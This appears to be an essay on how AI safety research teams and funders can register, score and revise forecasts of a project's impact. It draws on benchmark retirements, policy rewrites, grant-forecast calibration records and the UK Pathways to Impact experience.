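Suppose the team follows ten earlier methods that developers eventually adopted, each for a year after publication. Developers published tests of six of them, after 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 11 months, and had published none for the other four by the end of the year. The average of the six is 6.3 months, which is too short because it ignores the four longest waits. For an exponential waiting time, the standard estimate divides all the months of waiting by the number of tests that appeared:

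(38 + 4 × 12) / 6 ≈ 14.3 months.

This average corresponds to a median of about 10 months. Morris and colleagues' table includes an extreme case of censoring. For research projects at an Australian hospital, it gives a range of 3.9 to 5.7 years from ethics approval to first publication if the results were positive. The range for negative or inconclusive results is 6.9 years to infinity, presumably because so many of those projects were still unpublished when the researchers stopped counting.

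Waiting longer helps only if B will eventually appear. A developer may use the method and never say so, in which case no later check will find B. The next table repeats the calculation for different shares of working routes that ever show B, again assuming no false alarms.

| Time of check | All show B | 80% show B | 50% show B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| 12 months | 5.3% | 6.3% | 7.7% |
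| 24 months | 2.7% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| After an unlimited wait | 0% | 2.2% | 5.3% |

If developers never disclose half of their use of the research, a lack of disclosures alone can't bring the probability of use below the funder's 5% threshold, so the team needs a different indicator rather than a later check date.

The team originally estimated that B appears within 12 months for half of all working routes. This could mean that every developer eventually publishes its test, with a median wait of 12 months. It could also mean that half of them publish within the year and the rest never do. If B has not appeared after 12 months, the probability falls to 5.3% in both cases. After a second year without B, it would fall to 2.7% in the first case but stay at 5.3% in the second. The team should say which it means when it registers the estimate.

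### Indicators that stop existing

AI developers can adopt a method much faster than hospitals can, as Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting shows. But the tests and documents that outsiders check can disappear quickly, as happened twice in February 2026.

Suppose the reward-hacking team had registered this forecast in 2025: "By the end of 2026 a developer will report that our method does not lower its model's score on SWE-bench Verified." Developers routinely published their scores on this benchmark of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI, which created it, announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped publishing its scores. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct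 solutions. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce details of some problems or solutions from memory. A higher score might therefore mean only that a model had seen more of the answers during training.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If the team had added "or whichever benchmark OpenAI recommends instead", it would have switched to a benchmark that OpenAI also stopped recommending.

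A benchmark can also keep its name while the measurement changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A scaffold is the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. A higher score after that month may therefore reflect the upgraded scaffold.

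The other change was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. On 10 February, Anthropic restated a requirement to write an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a threshold for AI research ability. The document would identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. A team hoping to contribute to a safety case might well have chosen this document as an indicator.

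Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company no longer commits to an affirmative case and has replaced the threshold with a more demanding one. Anthropic now recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument" about catastrophic risk at certain thresholds, and its new risk reports may include some of the same analysis. The forecast "Anthropic will cite our monitor in its first affirmative case" could no longer come true as written, however good the monitor was.

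This rewrite was public, unlike the silent changes Zhu counted, but a team would still have had to keep up with it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. In the first, Anthropic clarified its definition of the new threshold after readers pointed out that it was ambiguous.

An indicator can also disappear because it was met. Anthropic introduced a safety roadmap, a public list of goals, with the new policy. In April it removed the goal of launching a set of ambitious research projects because it had launched them, and listed more detailed goals in its place. Someone who looked for the goal in May might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had abandoned it.

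### Wording that survives a rewrite

The monitoring group can keep an entry usable when a document's name changes by describing the document's function instead. For example, it could write "a public document in which Anthropic argues that the risk of sabotage by one of its models is acceptably low", which would cover an affirmative case, the sabotage risk reports and the risk reports under the new policy. Broader wording is easier to satisfy, so the group should give it a higher probability and state what doesn't count, such as a blog post.

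A successor clause specifies what replaces an indicator that no longer exists and who decides. For the coding forecast, it might read: "If frontier developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, we will use the coding benchmark that most of them report on the check date. If the named reviewer judges that no benchmark serves the purpose, the forecast is void." The reviewer is needed because a popular benchmark may be as flawed as the one it replaced.

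Counting model releases instead of months can also help. A developer can adopt a training method only when it trains a model, so the indicator cannot appear in a year without new models. Suppose the route has a 10% chance of working and, if it works, each new model has a 20% chance of being the first whose system card names the method. Three releases without a mention lower the probability that the route works to 5.4%. If the developer delays its plans and releases only one model in that time, the probability falls only to 8.2%.

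The deadline could be "the developer's third new frontier model after our paper, or 31 December 2028, whichever comes first". Without the calendar date, the forecast might never end. The team also has to specify in the entry whether minor updates count as new models. If the indicator would appear in a risk report, the team could count reports instead of models, because Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

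A team should also decide beforehand whether an indicator that appears a few days late still counts, because afterwards it will probably have a good excuse for the delay. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and said the extra time had improved them. It then extended the interval to six months.

### Short timelines and slow routes

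Some people would object to waiting this long for slow routes. If AI systems will soon be able to cause a catastrophe, or to do alignment research better than people can, then a route that takes five years will be too slow. On this view, training students or waiting for legislation is worthless, and a team should work only on routes that could succeed within a year or two.

The argument works for someone who is confident about the deadline, the date after which the research can no longer help. But forecasters disagree about such dates by decades, and a slow route keeps some value unless the deadline is almost certain to come first. The next table compares a route that takes one year with one that takes five, assuming the deadline also has an exponential waiting time.

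| Median time until the deadline | One-year route finishes in time | Five-year route finishes in time | How many times more useful the slow route must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 63% | 10% | 6.3 |
| 3 years | 79% | 31% | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 93% | 71% | 1.3 |
| 25 years | 97% | 87% | 1.1 |

Even if the median deadline is three years away, a five-year route is better if it would reduce risk more than two and a half times as much as the fast one. A law that binds every developer might do that, but a second paper on the same method probably wouldn't. However, the assumption behind the table favours slow routes because it leaves some chance of a very late deadline. Someone who is sure that the deadline will come in two to four years should give the five-year route no value.

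Fast progress on benchmarks gives some support to short estimates. On SWE-bench Pro, the success rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But the benchmark has serious flaws, and there is no agreed way to convert a score into a date.

A forecast can include the deadline directly. Christiano's 10% estimate for the Alignment Research Center counts only success before AI makes the researchers' labour obsolete. But a reader who expects a different deadline can't easily adjust the estimate, because it doesn't separate the risk of running out of time from the difficulty of the research.

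A team with a slow route should register the probability that the route will work by, say, 2031, and the probability that 2031 will be soon enough. Readers can then replace the second with their own estimate. The team should also register a sign it expects to see within the first year. This matters even more if timelines are short, because there will be fewer chances to change course. If there is still time in 2031, funders will have to choose between fast and slow routes, and the 2031 check will give them evidence they lack today about slow routes.

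## Keeping, scoring and revising the record

To check a prediction in 2031, someone must still be able to find what the team predicted, and know who should judge the result and what decision depends on it. A register entry can hold all of this on a page or two. The team should keep the entry somewhere that dates every change and lets people add text but not delete it.

### A complete entry

The entry below is for the reward-hacking team, which plans to publish its paper at the end of September 2027. All the details are invented, including the probabilities, which come from the earlier worked example.

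| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Date | 4 January 2027, before work starts. Version 1. |
| Route | The team that trains a frontier developer's coding models will use our method on a released model by 30 September 2030, because customers will not pay for code that only passes its own tests. Probability: 10%. |
| Actor | Training teams at the companies on the attached list. |
| Start of the clock | The day we publish the paper and code, planned for 30 September 2027. If we are late, the dates for the route, A and B move by the same delay. If we have not published by 31 March 2028, those forecasts are void. Probability that we publish by then: 85%. |
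| Indicator A | By 30 September 2028, staff of a listed company who did not work on this project cite our paper in a paper, post or system card. Probability: 63%. |
| Indicator B | By 30 September 2028, a listed company publishes a test of our method on its own training environments. Probability: 9.5%. If the route works but B has not appeared by then, we give B a 50% chance of appearing in the following year. |
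| Combinations | Both: 9.5%. A alone: 53.5%. Neither: 37%. We assume that anyone who publishes a test will cite the paper. |
| Baseline | If we do not do this project, there is a 50% chance that by 31 January 2028 someone else will publish a method that reduces reward hacking at least as much for the same cost. We attach a list of groups working on the problem, a note of how we searched, and one developer's answer about its own plans. |
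| Judge | A named researcher with no ties to us, our funder or the listed companies, and a named deputy. If they cannot find enough evidence to decide, they record "not assessed" and explain why. |
| First check, 30 September 2028 | Neither sign: we stop. Both signs: we ask the funder to expand the project. A alone: we continue for a year. |
| Second check, 30 September 2029 | If B is still absent, we stop. |

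The rules for the first check follow from the funder's 5% threshold and the earlier figures of 2.7% with neither sign and 7.5% with A alone. For the second check, suppose that failed routes go on producing B at 5% a year. The chance of seeing A but still no B after two years is then 0.20 if the route works and about 0.52 if it fails, so the probability that it works falls to

0.1 × 0.20 / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.52) ≈ 4.1%.

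If the team instead thought that a developer that had published nothing in the first year would never publish, the probability would stay near 8%. The second check then couldn't lead anyone to stop, so the team should leave it out.

Much of the entry consists of definitions, because forecasters often regret vague wording later. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at old forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead and found that he could learn little from them. Many were too imprecise to judge. Even when a forecast is precise, the information needed to check it may be hard to find, which is why there is a "not assessed" option.

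### Scoring the two forecasts

The Brier score is the usual name for the squared forecast error in the earlier comparison of A and B. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If A happens and B does not, the team scores

(0.63 − 1)² ≈ 0.137 for A and (0.095 − 0)² ≈ 0.009 for B.

The average is 0.073, which looks excellent. But the same two forecasts could have earned very different scores.

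| Result | Chance, by the team's own figures | Score for A | Score for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9.5% | 0.137 | 0.819 | 0.478 |
| A alone | 53.5% | 0.137 | 0.009 | 0.073 |
| Neither | 37% | 0.397 | 0.009 | 0.203 |

The team will get its worst Brier score if a developer publishes a test of the method, because it gave that outcome a low probability. Yet this is the best outcome, and the project may be very good. A funder should therefore use the Brier score only to decide how far to trust the forecasters, never to decide whether the project succeeded.

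One entry can't settle that second question either. A rival team that had given A 90% and B 1% would have averaged 0.005 if A happened alone, but it might have been overconfident and lucky. Even if 63% is exactly right, A has a 37% chance of not happening.

With thirty projects the funder can learn more. Suppose that each team gave A a probability of 63%, and that A appeared for only ten of them. If the forecasts were right and the projects independent, a result that low would happen about once in a thousand times, so the funder could safely conclude that its teams were too optimistic. Testing forecasts of rare signs takes a longer record. If each of the thirty teams also gave B a probability of 9.5%, and those forecasts were right, there would still be a 5% chance that B never appeared, so its absence would be only moderate evidence against the forecasts. The projects will also not be fully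 independent, because their outcomes all depend on a few developers. If one of these companies stops publishing its tests, many forecasts will fail together.

### How accurate grant forecasts have been

Two funders have published such records. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invites staff who recommend a grant to add predictions about it, such as whether the grantee will reach a milestone by a given date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviews the 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false by March 2022.

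On average, the probabilities were close to how often the events happened, except at the extremes. Events that staff thought more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of them. Events in the lowest group, with an average forecast of 6%, happened 12% of the time. Prieto concluded that the forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events forecast at 30% happened about 30% of the time. A reader objected that small errors in the same direction across several groups add up to general overconfidence. Open Philanthropy then fitted a line through the ten groups and found a slope between 0.77 and 1.00, where 1 would be perfect, so the reader was probably right.

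The average Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. In a set of slides, Open Philanthropy split this figure into parts:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

The 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is tiny. The 0.250 reflects how uncertain the events were, since about half of them happened. The 0.037 is resolution, the credit a forecaster gets for giving higher probabilities to the events that do happen, and the maximum was 0.25. So the staff were about right on average but not very good at telling which grants would meet their goals. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can learn calibration by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, while resolution takes research, and most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes.

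GiveWell, which recommends grants mostly in global health, found a similar pattern. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 forecasts with known results out of 660 that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Events they thought likely happened a little less often than forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened a little more often. Forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events occurred. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines.

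The reward-hacking team could reasonably conclude that its estimates should be less extreme, but the comparison is rough because many of the published examples are about what the grantee will do, such as hiring staff. That is easier to predict than what a company will do with somebody else's method. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually also scored it, often because nobody else knew the grant well enough. Prieto warns that this person may choose easy events or interpret an ambiguous result generously. Using an outside judge removes the bias in interpretation, but only for signs that an outsider can see.

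Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones in Open Philanthropy's data. But staff chose their own questions and may have made long-range forecasts only where they felt confident, so this result is no reason to trust a distant date in a register entry.

### Changing an entry without hiding the first version

A team will learn things that make its entry look foolish, and it should be free to say so in an amendment that gives the date, the old text, the new text and the reason. The original stays on the same page. Readers need both texts in full, since the unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks showed that a short changelog is not enough.

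Suppose an engineer tells the team in March 2028 that her company has started testing the method, and the team raises B from 9.5% to 60%. If the company publishes the test in August, the original forecast scores 0.819 and the amended one scores 0.16. The judge should report both, because a funder who saw only the amended score would think the team had foreseen the test, and one who saw only the original would not learn that the team had responded sensibly to the news.

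An amendment can't change the forecast for an event whose result the team already knows, and it shouldn't move a deadline without recording the change. For a water chlorination grant in January 2022, GiveWell gave a 60% probability that its best estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. In April it lacked the data to update the estimate. GiveWell sensibly plans to check the prediction once it has made the update, but in a register the judge would record the April forecast as "not assessed" and score the later check under its own date, so that readers could see that the timetable had slipped. Slipping timetables were one of the main things GiveWell learned about.

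The team should list unplanned effects separately. For example, a developer might ignore the team's training method but use its collection of cheating solutions to test a monitor, much as Anthropic did with datasets from earlier papers. The team should record the evidence for this use, the date it found out, and whether it had been looking for such uses. The judge confirms the facts but gives no score, since there was no forecast. If several teams' datasets were used in ways nobody planned, the funder can ask the next team to register that route in advance to test whether the pattern holds.

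### What the grades of MATS research plans predict

Making people write down their plans might itself improve the research, and a reader might be able to pick out the best projects from those plans. AI safety has a little evidence on whether readers can do this. MATS fellows write a research plan partway through the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those grades with mentors' ratings of the fellows and with later publications. It uses rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put people in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

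| Cohort | Fellows with a mentor rating | Correlation with mentor's rating | With having any publication | With number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8.0 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The analysis has no named author and reads like a working document. It belongs to the same set of pages as *MATS fellow selection*, which is marked as generated on 10 May 2026, and it uses records that probably only MATS holds. It describes the correlation with mentors' ratings as decreasing, but with this many fellows each figure could easily be off by 0.2 by chance, so the decline may be noise. None of the three figures clearly differs from zero.

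The publication figures are even weaker for cohort 9.0, which held its closing symposium on 28 March (MATS, 2026), only six weeks before the analysis.

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) has the instructions and grading rubric for an earlier cohort. Out of 100 points, 20 were for explaining the threat that the project addresses, 40 for its theory of change, and 40 for planned activities and outputs. Graders checked whether the outputs were specific and had dates, and whether they would provide enough information to judge the project's success. The rubric did not require probabilities or signs of what other people would do with the work. MATS modelled the plan on an ideal grant application and wanted fellows to learn to explain their research persuasively. The rubric later changed, and by cohort 9.0 the scale was different too. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives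 an average grade of 2.8 for that cohort, compared with about 79 in the two before.

These correlations test whether graders can recognise promising fellows from their plans, and it seems they barely can. The correlations can't show whether writing a plan is useful, because every fellow had to write one, which leaves no comparison group, and the analysis does not check whether anything in the plans came true. The fellows also wrote their plans partway through their research rather than before it. Mentors' ratings are an odd measure to use too, because they cover the fellow's skill, knowledge and commitment, not the project's influence. If anything, the 2024 arrangements should have raised the correlation, since MATS told fellows to assume that their mentor would read the plan and take it into account.

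A funder should not rank projects by how convincing their register entries are, because an entry becomes useful when somebody compares it with what happened.

Registration itself remains untested in this field, since none of the 17 audited talent programmes had fixed its measures in advance.

### Pathways to Impact

British researchers have much longer experience describing their impact in advance. The research councils introduced a requirement called Pathways to Impact in 2009. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants wrote a two-page plan for working with people outside academia and creating change there, and a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how.

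Some of them made things up. Chubb and Watermeyer's *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2016) examined what 50 academics in Britain and Australia, where funders had a similar requirement, thought of these statements. Their post about the study, *Impact sensationalism* (2016), reports that academics called the projections "illusions" and "made up stories". One British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another did not believe such statements but thought they helped win money. An Australian professor claimed any academic who had never bluffed in this way would be in trouble with their head of department.

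Others disagreed. A lecturer thought that applicants were being imaginative rather than dishonest. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could tell plausible claims from fictitious ones. He may be right that few proposals go too far, since a sample of fifty academics can show that exaggeration happens but not how common it is. His confidence in reviewers seems less justified, because they can reject an absurd claim but can't tell a plausible exaggeration from a sincere forecast until somebody checks the result.

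UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the councils, dropped both documents from 1 March 2020. It wanted to reduce bureaucracy for applicants and let them discuss impact throughout an application, according to its notice, *Pathways to Impact*. Neither reason concerns whether the statements were true. UKRI returned to the subject in January 2022, when it opened a consultation on what role impact should play in proposals, according to Research Professional News' *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement from applications* (2022).

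People wrote these statements, like register entries, for readers who were about to award money. Unlike register entries, the statements had no probability or later score to penalize exaggeration. If the reward-hacking team believes that B has a 9.5% chance but writes 50% to impress its funder, its expected Brier score for B worsens from 0.086 to 0.25. But the judge won't score B until September 2028, long after the grant decision, and a bad score won't hurt a team that never applies for money again. The funder can remove much of the temptation by asking for the probabilities only after it has decided to pay.

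### Chasing the sign

People may start to work toward the indicator instead of the goal behind it. For example, the reward-hacking team could ask a friend at a developer to cite its paper. If enough teams did this, 80% of failed routes might produce A instead of 60%. The absence of A would then lower the probability that the route works only to 5.3%, which would no longer give the funder a reason to stop.

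B is much harder to fake, because a company has to spend money on the test and publish the result. A team that aims for B has to make its method easy to run and persuade a developer to try it, which is what the route requires. So the answer to this objection is to choose signs that are expensive for someone else to produce and give the rest little weight.

Forecasters can also game the score by adding easy questions. The two forecasts in the entry have an expected Brier score of about 0.16. If the team added eight predictions that were certain to come true, such as "we will hold weekly meetings", its expected average would drop to 0.03 without any improvement in judgment. The funder should choose, or at least approve, the questions and score the same kinds of question for every team.

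The records of these funders and research councils offer little evidence either way on whether people chase registered signs. The interviews cover exaggeration before a grant, not what researchers did with the money afterwards. The objection rests mostly on reasoning, but it is strong enough to justify the precautions, especially since they take almost no effort.

### Research without a known destination

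An Australian professor in Chubb and Watermeyer's interviews thought that asking researchers to predict their impact was a "dumb question", like asking an explorer what he was going to discover. Other interviewees said that it misrepresents how science works. On this view, a team that has registered a route to impact will keep following it even after finding something more interesting.

The list of unplanned effects partly addresses this, since nobody loses credit for a discovery they did not foresee. A team can also amend or abandon its route, and a stopping rule might free people from a dull project sooner. But the British experience suggests that formal permission is not enough. Under the councils' policy, applicants who saw no route to impact could explain why in the statement, and the councils insisted that the quality of the research came first. Chubb and Watermeyer still found that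 academics in theoretical fields felt the strongest moral tension. Reviewers disagreed about whether the statement affected funding, so applicants could not rule out that an honest answer would hurt their chances.

The interviews support the narrower claim that exploratory researchers will invent routes to impact if they think their funding depends on having one. No one involved measured whether the research got worse. An alignment funder should let exploratory teams write "we don't yet know who would use this" and should fund some that do, because applicants will trust past funding decisions more than the guidance notes.

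### Forgotten entries

The complaint with the best evidence is that people write these documents and then ignore them. The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* describes applicants as often leaving the British statements until the end and believing that they had no real effect on funding decisions.

Open Philanthropy's numbers are more informative, because its staff had a database, a routine for scoring and a personal interest in the results. By March 2022, 1,345 of their 2,850 predictions were ready for scoring. Staff had scored 743 of these as true or false, marked 115 as not assessed, and left 487, or 36%, overdue. The backlog was partly deliberate, since staff wait to score the predictions for an active grant until they consider renewing it. But Prieto warns that the unscored predictions may differ from the scored ones in ways that are hard to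 guess. GiveWell had followed up individual forecasts for years, but it didn't collect them in a database and look at them together until 2023.

A register can reduce this problem by giving the check date to the judge as well as the team, which will be busy with its next paper by then. The funder could also hold back a small final payment until the judge reports, and publish the number of overdue entries. If a third of the forecasts are missing, readers should be suspicious of the average score of the rest, particularly if the teams chose which ones to submit.

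### The cost to small teams

UKRI dropped Pathways to Impact to reduce bureaucracy, and around the same time was also cutting the number of mandatory questions researchers had to answer about their results. Unlike large universities, a three-person non-profit doesn't employ people to help with such forms.

The work takes fairly few hours, though. MATS estimates that its research plan takes five to eight hours to write. Open Philanthropy's staff attach three to eight predictions to a grant, most of which take seconds or minutes. A full entry takes longer because the team must search for other groups and look for base rates, so it probably needs about two person-days, plus half a day for the judge. Two days is about 0.3% of a year's work for three people, but nearly 5% of a two-month grant for one person, which is hard to justify for a forecast about a single small paper.

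A funder can do most of this work. It can write the definitions once, keep a shared list of developers and competing groups, and pay one person to judge thirty entries. It will also gain more than any single team, because only the funder has enough forecasts to learn from.

Quicker entries are also less informative. If Prieto's colleague is right, a team that spends five minutes on its probabilities can still be roughly calibrated, and a funder with many such entries can learn whether its teams are generally too hopeful. But the funder will learn less about which teams to support. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether more effort on each forecast would be worthwhile, and nobody has published a trial that would settle the question.

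### When not to write one

The reward-hacking team's entry is worth two days of work because the first check will probably matter. By the team's own figures, there is a 37% chance that it will end the project and a 9.5% chance that it will expand it. Some projects have much less to gain:

- A developer that tests a safety method on its own models has a direct route. It should measure whether the models got safer.
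- A team working under a confidentiality agreement may know that no sign will ever become public. It can keep a private record with its partner, but outsiders would learn nothing from a forecast that they cannot check.
- A project may be so cheap, or its funding so firmly settled, that no result would change anyone's plans. An entry is then worthwhile only if a funder will add it to a larger record.
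- Early theoretical work may have no identifiable user. A made-up actor and a made-up date would only repeat the mistakes of Pathways to Impact.

In the last case, the team can write two sentences instead of two pages. The first states the question the team wants to answer, and the second gives a date by which it will either name someone who could use the answer or say that it still can't.
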